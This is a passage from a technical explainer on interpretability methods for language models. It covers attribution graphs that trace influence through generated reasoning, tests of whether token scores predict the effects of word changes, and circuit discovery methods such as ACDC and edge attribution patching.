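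Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which give a sensible reason for an output, from faithful ones, which describe how the model actually reached it. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, and concede that the alternative weights should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one. A token graph is meant to be faithful, so the concession matters more here than the defence. Attention weights accurately record what each position read, but they don't show that the output depended on it. Tracing them through more layers, or replacing them with better measures of contribution, makes the record more complete but still doesn't show that dependence.

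## How can a graph follow influence through a generated answer?

The token graphs described so far explain a single forward pass, which produces one token. To write a longer answer, a language model runs once per token, and everything it has already written becomes part of its input. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the answer may depend mostly on the model's own text.

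Suppose a prompt contains the sentences p1 ("Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens") and p2 ("She gives away 5 pens"). The model writes g1 ("Ann has 12 pens") and then g2 ("She has 7 left"). The model can calculate the 7 from g1 and p2, with little direct use of p1. A method that scores only how much g2 draws directly on the prompt will therefore rate p1 as unimportant, even though the 7 depends on p1 through g1.

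A graph of the last forward pass only partly solves this. It can trace information that moves from the prompt through the positions of generated tokens, but it takes the words at those positions as given. It therefore leaves out the influence of p1 on the choice of "12", which occurred in an earlier forward pass.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3 8B questions that required finding several facts in a long text. They traced its correct answers back with AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. When the model reasoned before answering, the reasoning tokens received from about 80% to over 90% of the total score, and the share grew with the length of the reasoning. They also ranked the prompt tokens alone and measured what share of the relevant ones ranked in the top 10%. This share fell from 26%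 when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first.

### How CAGE propagates influence

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). They use the name "attribution graph" for a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the response, not learned features. The method works as follows:

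1. For each generated token, run a base attribution method, which can be any method that scores how much each earlier token influenced a prediction. Keep the scores for earlier generated tokens as well as for the prompt.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each generated token's incoming scores by their sum. This gives the edge weight A(t, j) from token j to token t.
3. For each prompt token p, compute its total influence on t as Y(t, p) = A(t, p) + Σ A(t, g) · Y(g, p), where the sum runs over the generated tokens g before t.
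4. To explain several output tokens together, add up their totals.

All edges run forward in time, and prompt tokens have no incoming edges. In matrix form, the totals are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the power Aᵏ covers all routes with k edges. The series ends because no route can have more edges than there are tokens.

The same arithmetic works for sentences. Suppose g1 draws 0.9 on p1 and 0.1 on p2, while g2 draws 0.1 on p1, 0.2 on p2 and 0.7 on g1. The totals for g2 are then:

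- p1: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73
- p2: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

The direct edges alone would give p2 twice the score of p1. CAGE ranks p1 higher because most of g1's influence on g2 came from p1. Like attention rollout, CAGE multiplies weights along routes, but it does so across generated text instead of across layers.

Walker and Ewetz compare CAGE with what they call row attribution, the usual practice of discarding the scores on generated tokens and adding up the rest. Explaining the whole response at once only partly fixes row attribution. In the example, adding the direct scores of g1 and g2 gives the right order, with 1.0 for p1 and 0.3 for p2. But the sum counts every generated sentence equally, so a digression that nothing later depended on would contribute as much as g1.

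### What the constraints on the weights cost

In CAGE, the edge weights into each generated token are never negative and sum to 1. Without these constraints, scores above 1 can grow at every step and negative scores can flip sign repeatedly along a route. But the constraints also give a prompt sentence that made the answer less likely a weight of zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence. And because the weights sum to 1 and every route ends in the prompt, the prompt tokens always share the full credit, even for a fact that came from the model's training.

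Walker and Ewetz tested the constraints on 100 questions and concluded that both are essential, but this holds for only one of the two base methods they tried. With scores from replacing sentences, Qwen3 8B's error was lowest with both constraints (0.186, against 0.212 without normalization and 0.214 with neither). With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, normalization made no real difference (0.351 with it and 0.346 without).

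### Gains over the same methods without the graph

The main experiments used four models, two versions each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. To save computation, the nodes were sentences. There were three datasets:

- Facts: the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for some of them, the response repeats three, and the method has to explain two of those.
- Math: short arithmetic problems with distractors ("Unrelated sentence.") between the real sentences.
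- MorehopQA: questions that require combining several facts from a passage and then doing something with the result, such as counting letters.

Walker and Ewetz used five base methods. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures how much the output's log-probability falls. Context length probing does the same but measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens. ReAGent replaces text with another model's suggestions. The other two methods are integrated gradients (IG) and attention multiplied by IG.

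They scored the results in two main ways. Attribution coverage, used only for Math, is the fraction of the real sentences whose share of the credit lies between half and one and a half times an equal share. RISE replaces prompt sentences from the highest score downwards and measures the area under the curve of the output's probability, so lower is better. (A variant, MAS, also takes account of the sizes of the scores.) These are the results for Qwen3 8B on Math:

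| Base method | Coverage without graph | Coverage with CAGE | RISE without graph | RISE with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × IG | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

Across all four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and at most 134%. It improved RISE and MAS in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. Some of these improvements were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

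Both sides of the comparison use the same base scores, so it isolates the effect of the graph. It is less helpful for choosing a base method, since IG has the best coverage in the table but some of the worst RISE scores. Coverage is based on the assumption that a good explanation credits every relevant sentence about equally. RISE replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which is also how perturbation computes its scores.

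### Cheaper tracing and signed scores

CAGE needs a separate set of scores for every generated token or sentence, which becomes slow for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace treats the whole answer as one target and scores everything before it in a single pass, using the proximity measure from ALTI. A second pass then explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first. FlashTrace drops any credit still on the reasoning after that. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128 on RISE, compared with 11.2 seconds and 0.116 for tracing every reasoning token separately.

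*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the restriction to non-negative weights. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens masked, keeping the written response fixed. A backward pass then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the tokens. The scores can be negative, and they add up exactly to the measured change. On a set of mathematics problems, DeltaTrace had a RISE score of 0.232 and FlashTrace 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on a task that involved retrieving the values of eight keys hidden in a long text, scoring 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429. RISE measures the probability of the entire response, which is what DeltaTrace explains, whereas FlashTrace starts from the final answer. DeltaTrace produces no edges between reasoning steps, so it gives p1 a score without showing that the influence went through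 g1.

### Summing features by token to study retrieval failures

CAGE's nodes are pieces of text, whereas *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from units inside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and adds them to the prompt. The paper investigates why models often answer wrongly even when these passages contain the evidence.

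They computed contributions between transcoder features, which are learned substitutes for MLP neurons, and summed them for each pair of tokens. The resulting graph, which they also call an attribution graph, shows how strongly one token influenced another, but not through which features.

Guo and colleagues compared the graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question-answering datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections per node, and importance was less concentrated on a single token. They also had fewer groups of three tokens with no edges between them and made more use of the middle layers. Guo and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of deeper, better integrated reasoning. That may be right, but longer answers can also produce longer paths, and using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers doesn't rule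 this out.

Next, they mixed relevant passages with irrelevant ones. When the model was right, more influence flowed among the words of the question. When it was wrong, more flowed from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this to mean that the model had focused on text that resembled the question before working out what the question meant.

They trained a classifier on 500 labelled graphs per dataset to detect wrong answers. Its accuracy was 11.53% higher, on average, than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This is a fairly weak baseline, because the model had no such training for judging its answers. They also changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In early layers they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved text, and in later layers they strengthened the connection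 between the question and the generated words. Accuracy on 667 questions with mixed passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This intervention is better evidence than the correlations because it changes what the model does. However, they compared it only with the unmodified model, so it is unclear whether the graphs were needed to find a helpful adjustment.

### Sentences as nodes in reasoning traces

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that sentences are a natural unit for reasoning because a sentence often corresponds to one step. They studied 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. An average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so its graph would have about 10,000 possible edges between sentences, compared with almost 9 million between tokens.

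They measured edges in two ways. One is resampling. They had the model continue 100 times from a point just after sentence i, and 100 times from just before it, keeping the second set only where the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The edge from i to a later sentence f is

P(f appears when i is kept) − P(f appears when i is replaced),

where a close match in meaning counts as f appearing. Because the model rewrites everything after the change, this captures the total effect of i, including any effect that passes through other sentences.

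The other way, attention suppression, keeps the text fixed. It blocks all later tokens from attending to sentence i, in every layer and head, and measures how far the model's predictions shift in each later sentence. Bogdan and colleagues intend this to isolate direct effects, but they acknowledge that it puts the model in a situation it was not trained for.

The two measures agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because one measure is noisy and the two capture partly different effects. Still, the weak agreement means a graph of direct edges is a poor guide to what would happen if the model had written a different sentence.

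One trace shows why total effects matter. The problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first settled on 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. Resampling identified this sentence as the turning point, but forcing an answer there did not, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation. Across the traces, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects on the final answer than those that carried out calculations. Suppression then linked particular steps to later ones, such as the decision to recheck "20" to the discovery that the two answers disagreed.

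*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which deletes a sentence, measures the change in the log-probability of each later sentence, and fits a linear model to the results. The paper compares AttriCoT with attention suppression on four models and five datasets by deleting the sentences each method ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability fell. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 cases (231 against 196 for one model on school mathematics, where higher is better). But the test deletes sentences just as AttriCoT does, which gives it an advantage over a method that blocks attention.

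### What merging hides

Merging many units into one node can make a graph show routes that don't exist in the model. Suppose the model writes "Ann has 12 pens and 6 pencils", drawing half on a sentence about pens and half on one about pencils. It then writes "Each of her 4 friends can have 3 pens", drawing only on the first half of its previous sentence. If each node is a sentence, the sentence about pencils gets half the credit for the conclusion, although changing the number of pencils wouldn't change the conclusion. A graph with finer nodes could separate the two routes.

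The method of combining scores also affects which edges look strong. When a base method scores tokens, CAGE averages the scores over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. If one decisive token in a 20-token sentence scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. A five-token sentence with a single score of 0.5 averages 0.1, so it ranks higher. Summing features lets opposite effects cancel. If one feature at a token contributes 5 and another contributes −4, the merged edge has a weight of 1, the same as for a token whose only feature contributes 1.

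*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) merges even more, treating each turn of a conversation as a node. Starting from a claim in the model's last message, the method finds the earlier turns that influenced it most, then repeats this from those turns until it reaches something the user wrote. In customer-service conversations, this raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, judged against reference graphs produced by other language models. But whenever the method reaches one of the model's earlier messages, it traces the whole message, including parts unrelated to the claim. Tang and colleagues considered smaller nodes but expected a much messier graph, with edge weights that would be hard to compare between fragments.

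## Do token graphs predict what happens when a word is changed?

A token graph scores each word in the prompt for its influence on the output. You can check the scores directly by changing words, running the model again and seeing whether changes to the high-scoring words affect the output most. This check requires the extra runs that token graphs avoid, but if a method passes on a good sample of prompts, people can use it on other prompts without those runs.

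### Deletion, insertion and ERASER

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes words in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the model's probability for its original answer. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early. An insertion test starts from a blank text and adds the words back in the same order, and with a good ranking the probability should rise early. The area under or over the probability curve summarizes each test as one number.

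In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two simpler measures for a chosen set of words:

- comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the chosen words
- sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability with only the chosen words

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.3 when the chosen words are removed, and to 0.8 when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on the chosen words, and a low sufficiency score means that those words were nearly enough by themselves.

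Both measures are needed because several words in a text can support the same prediction. If a review contains "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word alone keeps the probability at 0.9, then choosing only "dreadful" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0. The same OR problem makes edge weights hard to define.

When a method gives scores instead of a fixed set of words, the tester has to choose how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also repeated the test with random scores, because deleting half of a text usually affects the prediction whichever half it is. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text.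 On a task of checking claims against evidence, attention scored 0.037, barely higher than the 0.034 for random scores.

Their benchmark also records which words people marked as evidence. On articles about clinical trials, attention matched those marks far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), yet deleting the words it ranked highest barely changed the prediction (−0.002). The classifier was poor at this task, so the result is weak evidence about attention in general. Still, it shows that a ranking can match the words people marked without predicting how the model will respond when those words are deleted.

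### Unnatural inputs

The main objection to deletion is that it produces text unlike the model's training data. The probability may fall because the text is broken rather than because the model lost information it was using. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, makes this objection and adds that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing word, which hides its importance. Mihaila therefore judges methods by how well they agree with words that people marked. The paper proposes ExpNet, a small network that learns to predict these marks from BERT's attention. On posts containing hate speech, a task left out of its training, its F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best existing method. ExpNet is therefore good at finding plausible explanations, but we can't conclude from its agreement with people that BERT relied on the same words.

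One reply to the objection is a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scoring parts of every example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The shortened texts are then normal inputs for the new model. DeYoung and colleagues note that their own measures are similar but keep the existing model. A serious drawback of ROAR is that it tests the scores on a new model, when they were supposed to explain the original. If a text contains two redundant clues and the original model used only one, deleting that clue teaches the new model to use the other. Accuracy then hardly falls, and a correct explanation looks wrong. ROAR also requires a new round of training for every method and every fraction deleted, which is impractical for large language models.

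Another option is to replace a word with one of the same kind, such as a name with a name or a letter with a letter. The prompt stays natural, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing "good" to "great" may leave the prediction unchanged, while changing it to "bad" may reverse it. Activation patching depends on its counterfactual prompt in the same way. Trying several replacements helps and shows how noisy the measurement is.

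### The usual baselines and what they cost

A new method has to do better than simpler or cheaper ones. These are the most common baselines, roughly in order of cost:

- Random scores and token distance. These are free. Token distance scores a word by 1 divided by its distance from the answer, so it uses no information about the text.
- Raw attention. This is also nearly free, provided the program saves the attention weights.
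- Gradient × input. For each token, this multiplies every entry of its vector by the gradient of the output and adds up the results. It takes one backward pass.
- Relevance propagation. This starts with the output's logit and divides it among the inputs to each operation, layer by layer. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer add up to the logit. The version by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), *AttnLRP*, has special rules for attention and costs about as much as one backward pass.
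- Integrated gradients. This takes a forward and a backward pass for each step of the path along which it averages the gradient.
- Ablation-trained attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences, record the probability of the original response each time, and fit a linear model to the results. Each sentence's weight is its score. This takes one forward pass per random set.

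In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show how gradients can miss an effect. Let y = ReLU(a + b − 2) with a = b = 0. The sum inside the ReLU is negative, so y and both gradients are 0, but raising a to 2.1 makes y equal 0.1. Integrated gradients also gives zero if its path starts at a = b = −1, because the ReLU stays off all the way. Zero is correct for that comparison, since y is 0 at both points, but it is a poor guide to what a different replacement would do.

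ContextCite can take less computation than removing sentences one at a time. In one example it used 32 random sets for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a response usually depends on only a few sentences, so they fit the linear model with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They also borrowed a test from research on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The test removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and measures how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the response's actual probabilities. A method can do well only if its scores predict the effect of removing several sentences together. When two sentences are redundant, a linear model gives each about half the credit, so it wrongly predicts a loss from removing just one.

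### Generalized attention flow against the baselines

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared generalized attention flow, which sets the capacity of each edge from attention and gradients, with eleven other methods. They masked between 10% and 90% of the input tokens in BERT classifiers, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. The table shows the results for the version that multiplies attention by its gradient (higher is better).

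| Dataset | Generalized attention flow | Best baseline | Integrated gradients | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.427 | 0.405 (AttCAT) | 0.401 | 0.322 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.498 | 0.371 (AttCAT) | 0.350 | 0.354 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.429 | 0.443 (PartialLRP) | 0.409 | 0.260 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.439 | 0.434 (integrated gradients) | 0.434 | 0.304 |
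| AG News (news topics) | 0.398 | 0.393 (integrated gradients) | 0.393 | 0.249 |

AttCAT combines attention with the gradients of the token vectors, and PartialLRP is a form of relevance propagation. The advantage is large on IMDb but only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. Masking the lowest-scoring tokens first gave similar results, with generalized attention flow showing the smallest fall on every dataset except Yelp.

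The ranking of methods also changes with the measure. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell, at least one baseline matched or beat their method on four of the five datasets. They had no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of each drop would have happened however the words were ranked, especially since the average includes masking 90% of the text. Their method took 2.3 seconds for a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.7 for integrated gradients.

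These classifiers are encoders, so the results don't show whether flow's bias towards early tokens matters in practice. That takes a test on decoders.

### The RIFT experiment

Jin and colleagues ran such a test for RIFT, which scores a token by its single best route to the answer, and compared it with rollout and flow. They used three Qwen3 models, two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. There were four kinds of prompts:

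- Single-hop lookup: each record pairs a key with a letter, as in "river: M", and the model has to give the letter for one key.
- Two-hop lookup: the key leads to a word, which leads to a letter, and there is a competing chain.
- First-value recall: each key appears twice with different letters, and the model has to give the first.
- SQuAD: the model answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph with one word from it.

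They chose 12 words in each prompt. For the synthetic tasks, these came from the records that lead to the answer, from other records and from filler prose. They replaced each word with another of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter, and measured how much the answer's logit changed relative to the logit of a letter that was never a value in the prompt. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability instead. They repeated this with a second random replacement for each word and averaged the sizes of the two changes. A method's result for a prompt was the rank correlation between its scores for the 12 words and these averages.

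They had set out to test effective resistance, but while exploring 192 prompts for each of the two smaller models, they found that RIFT did much better. Because a result found this way may be partly luck, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and the criterion for success before measuring any effects on 576 new prompts. These prompts formed nine datasets, which differed in model and layout. In every dataset, RIFT had to beat token distance, rollout and flow, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that lay entirely above zero.

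RIFT passed all 27 comparisons. Its average correlation was between 0.52 and 0.68 in the nine datasets, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37 in any of them. The next table groups the prompts by task, and its last column gives the correlation between the effects of the two replacements.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Token distance | Agreement of two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
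| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

Token distance did well on two-hop lookup only because those prompts put the filler first and the relevant records right before the question. Flow did badly there for the same reason. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the 12 words in exact order from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, so its ranking contained no information about the text. The Llama model showed a weaker form of the same bias. Rollout also favored earlier words, and the correlation between its scores and closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54. The real effects had almost no relation to position, so this bias was an error. Both methods showed the bias toward early words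 that counting routes predicts for a decoder.

### How good is a correlation of 0.6?

The measured effects are noisy. Within the nine datasets, the effects of two replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared RIFT with the effect of a single replacement, and obtained correlations of 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of that agreement. These percentages don't measure how close RIFT is to a perfect score. Averaging two replacements removes some of the noise, and by their rough estimate a perfect method could reach 0.86 to 0.91 on the averages, compared with RIFT's 0.52 to 0.68.

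Much of RIFT's success comes from finding where the answer is. It ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 SQuAD prompts. For one question, about which animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat, it scored the answer, "monkey", highest and the word with the second-largest effect next. On the synthetic tasks, marking every word in the relevant records as important and every other word as unimportant would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. These words have small effects that are hard to measure, and the measurements from two replacements agreed at only 0.29 to 0.43. On SQuAD, however, RIFT's correlations for the two models were 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for the equivalent marking, so there it detected more than the location of the answer.

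RIFT's scores are also never negative, so they don't distinguish words that support the answer from words that count against it. When Jin and colleagues kept the sign of each effect, RIFT's correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.47. The three baselines reached 0.20 at most.

The widest path, a simpler score that rates a route only by its weakest edge, tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was 0.04 to 0.06 lower in the rest. Another simple score, the strongest attention weight from the answer position to the word in any layer, was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT. It is not surprising that these scores came close, since the best route from the word containing the answer went straight to the answer position in at least 94% of prompts. The evidence supports looking for one strong route instead of adding up many, but it gives much less reason to prefer resistances over other ways of scoring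 that route. Jin and colleagues added these comparisons after the main test.

They also tried gradient × input on the synthetic tasks, where it scored only 0.18 to 0.33. They left out integrated gradients and ContextCite, saying that these methods need a different level of computation, and they did not test AttnLRP either. RIFT takes about 1.3 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread, compared with 4.4 to 11.4 seconds for replacing every token in turn. But a backward pass through models of this size takes well under a second, so AttnLRP would also be fast enough for most purposes. It is unknown whether RIFT is more accurate than AttnLRP.

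The study has other limits. The longest prompt had 307 tokens, 448 of the 576 prompts were synthetic, and every answer was a single token. On SQuAD, the study used only questions the model had answered correctly. It tested rollout and flow without normalizing them for position. Long prompts would also be a practical problem because RIFT needs the attention weights from every layer, which fast implementations of attention don't return. For 10,000 tokens and 28 layers, those weights come to 2.8 billion numbers, even after averaging over heads.

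### Why HETA found better agreement for rollout

Rollout's correlation with the effects ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 in Jin and colleagues' nine datasets. Pramanik and colleagues reported considerably higher correlations for rollout, 0.49 for GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Token gradients did slightly worse, at 0.41 and 0.40, while Pramanik and colleagues' own method, HETA, reached 0.78 and 0.75. HETA starts with a rollout score weighted by the size of the vectors that attention moves. It multiplies this score by the sum of two measures: how sharply the output curves as the token's vector changes, and how far the predicted distribution shifts when the token is masked.

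The two experiments measured different effects. Pramanik and colleagues kept the words in the prompt, patched what each token contributed along the edges into the answer position, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. This patching is closer to what attention weights measure than replacing a word is, because a replaced word changes everything the model computes from that point on.

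The texts also differed. Pramanik and colleagues used short stories, biographies and passages with a distracting sentence between two related words. Importance may well depend on position in such texts, so a method that mostly tracks position could do reasonably well. Jin and colleagues suggest that rollout's bias did so much damage in their test because the relevant record could be almost anywhere in the prompt. A token-distance baseline would help test this explanation, but Pramanik and colleagues didn't include one in this test. The models differed as well, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

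Rollout did much worse on another test in the same paper. Each prompt joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, and the score was the share of credit on the passage minus the share on the story. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models, scoring from −0.52 to −0.39. However, the actual calculation must differ from the paper's description. The shares are supposed to add up to 1 and HETA never assigns negative credit, so HETA can't score above 1, but the paper reports scores from 4.25 to 5.10 for it.

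On a standard deletion test with GPT-J, the methods scored similarly: 0.52 for integrated gradients, 0.53 for rollout, 0.54 for ContextCite and 0.60 for HETA. HETA has an advantage on this test because the score it gives each token already includes the effect of masking that token.

Rollout did worse in a comparison outside language. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studied transformers that process data on gene activity in individual cells, and tested each method by perturbing the inputs it ranked highest. AttnLRP scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 in three comparisons, while rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885 (higher is better). Rollout's agreement with interventions therefore ranges from almost none to moderate, depending on the model, inputs and intervention, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that rollout will do well in another.

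## How are circuits of attention heads and layers found?

Circuit methods look for the parts of a model that produce an output, whereas token graphs show only which words influenced it. The nodes in a circuit graph are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers, and each graph usually covers a task rather than a single prompt.

Each component can receive information from everything that wrote to the residual stream before it, so there are many edges to choose from. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. They have about 32,000 edges between them because each head reads the stream in three ways. It computes a query at the position it writes to and a key at each position it could read from, and the match between the two determines the attention weight. It also computes a value at each position, which is the content it moves.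 The query, key and value each have their own incoming edges, so a head in the last layer, which has 144 nodes before it, has 432 incoming edges.

### Indirect object identification

Researchers usually try a new method first on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

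Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Their counterfactual prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer.

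They traced the circuit backwards with path patching, which patches only chosen paths out of a head. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and looked for the heads that changed the logit difference most. Then they asked which earlier heads influenced the queries of those heads, and continued in this way towards the input. In the order in which the model computes it, the circuit works as follows:

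1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction heads do the same job by another route, with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about "John" to the word after it.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) read this record and change the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John".
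3. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two more classes are the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and the backup name movers. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads do, a step that most automated methods leave to the researcher. For example, they applied a name mover's fixed matrix to the vectors of various names. The same name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because the circuit depends on detecting repeated names, they also inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that the indirect object's name appeared twice too.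 GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

However, the circuit omits the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running normally throughout. Disabling any one MLP except the first did little harm, but disabling all of those after the first made the model fail at the task.

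### ACDC

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Start with the full graph and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current node, temporarily replace what it carries with the activation from the counterfactual prompt, and run the model.
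3. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If removing the edge raises the average divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove it for good.
4. Move on to the next node once every edge into the current one has had its test.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the counterfactual prompts the first year ends in 01, so every continuation is about equally good. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

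The result of each ACDC test depends on what the algorithm has already removed. For example, suppose a model computes the OR function y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, and ACDC replaces removed inputs with 0. If ACDC tests a first, it removes a because y stays at 1. It then keeps b because removing b as well would lower y to 0. In the opposite order, it would keep a and remove b. The circuit therefore contains only the input tested last, even though the model uses both.

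*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and also between repeated runs under the same conditions. But edges found for one kind of token usually helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Finding two different circuits for a task is therefore only weak evidence that there are two different mechanisms.

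ACDC is also sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference. This is expected, because removing a head that lowers the logit of the right name improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found these heads only at very small thresholds.

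Conmy and colleagues judged success partly by overlap with circuits that people had found by hand, but they warn that these circuits are not fully reliable. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and probably includes some unnecessary ones and misses others that matter.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from node u to node v the score

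s(u → v) = (x(u) − x′(u)) · g(v),

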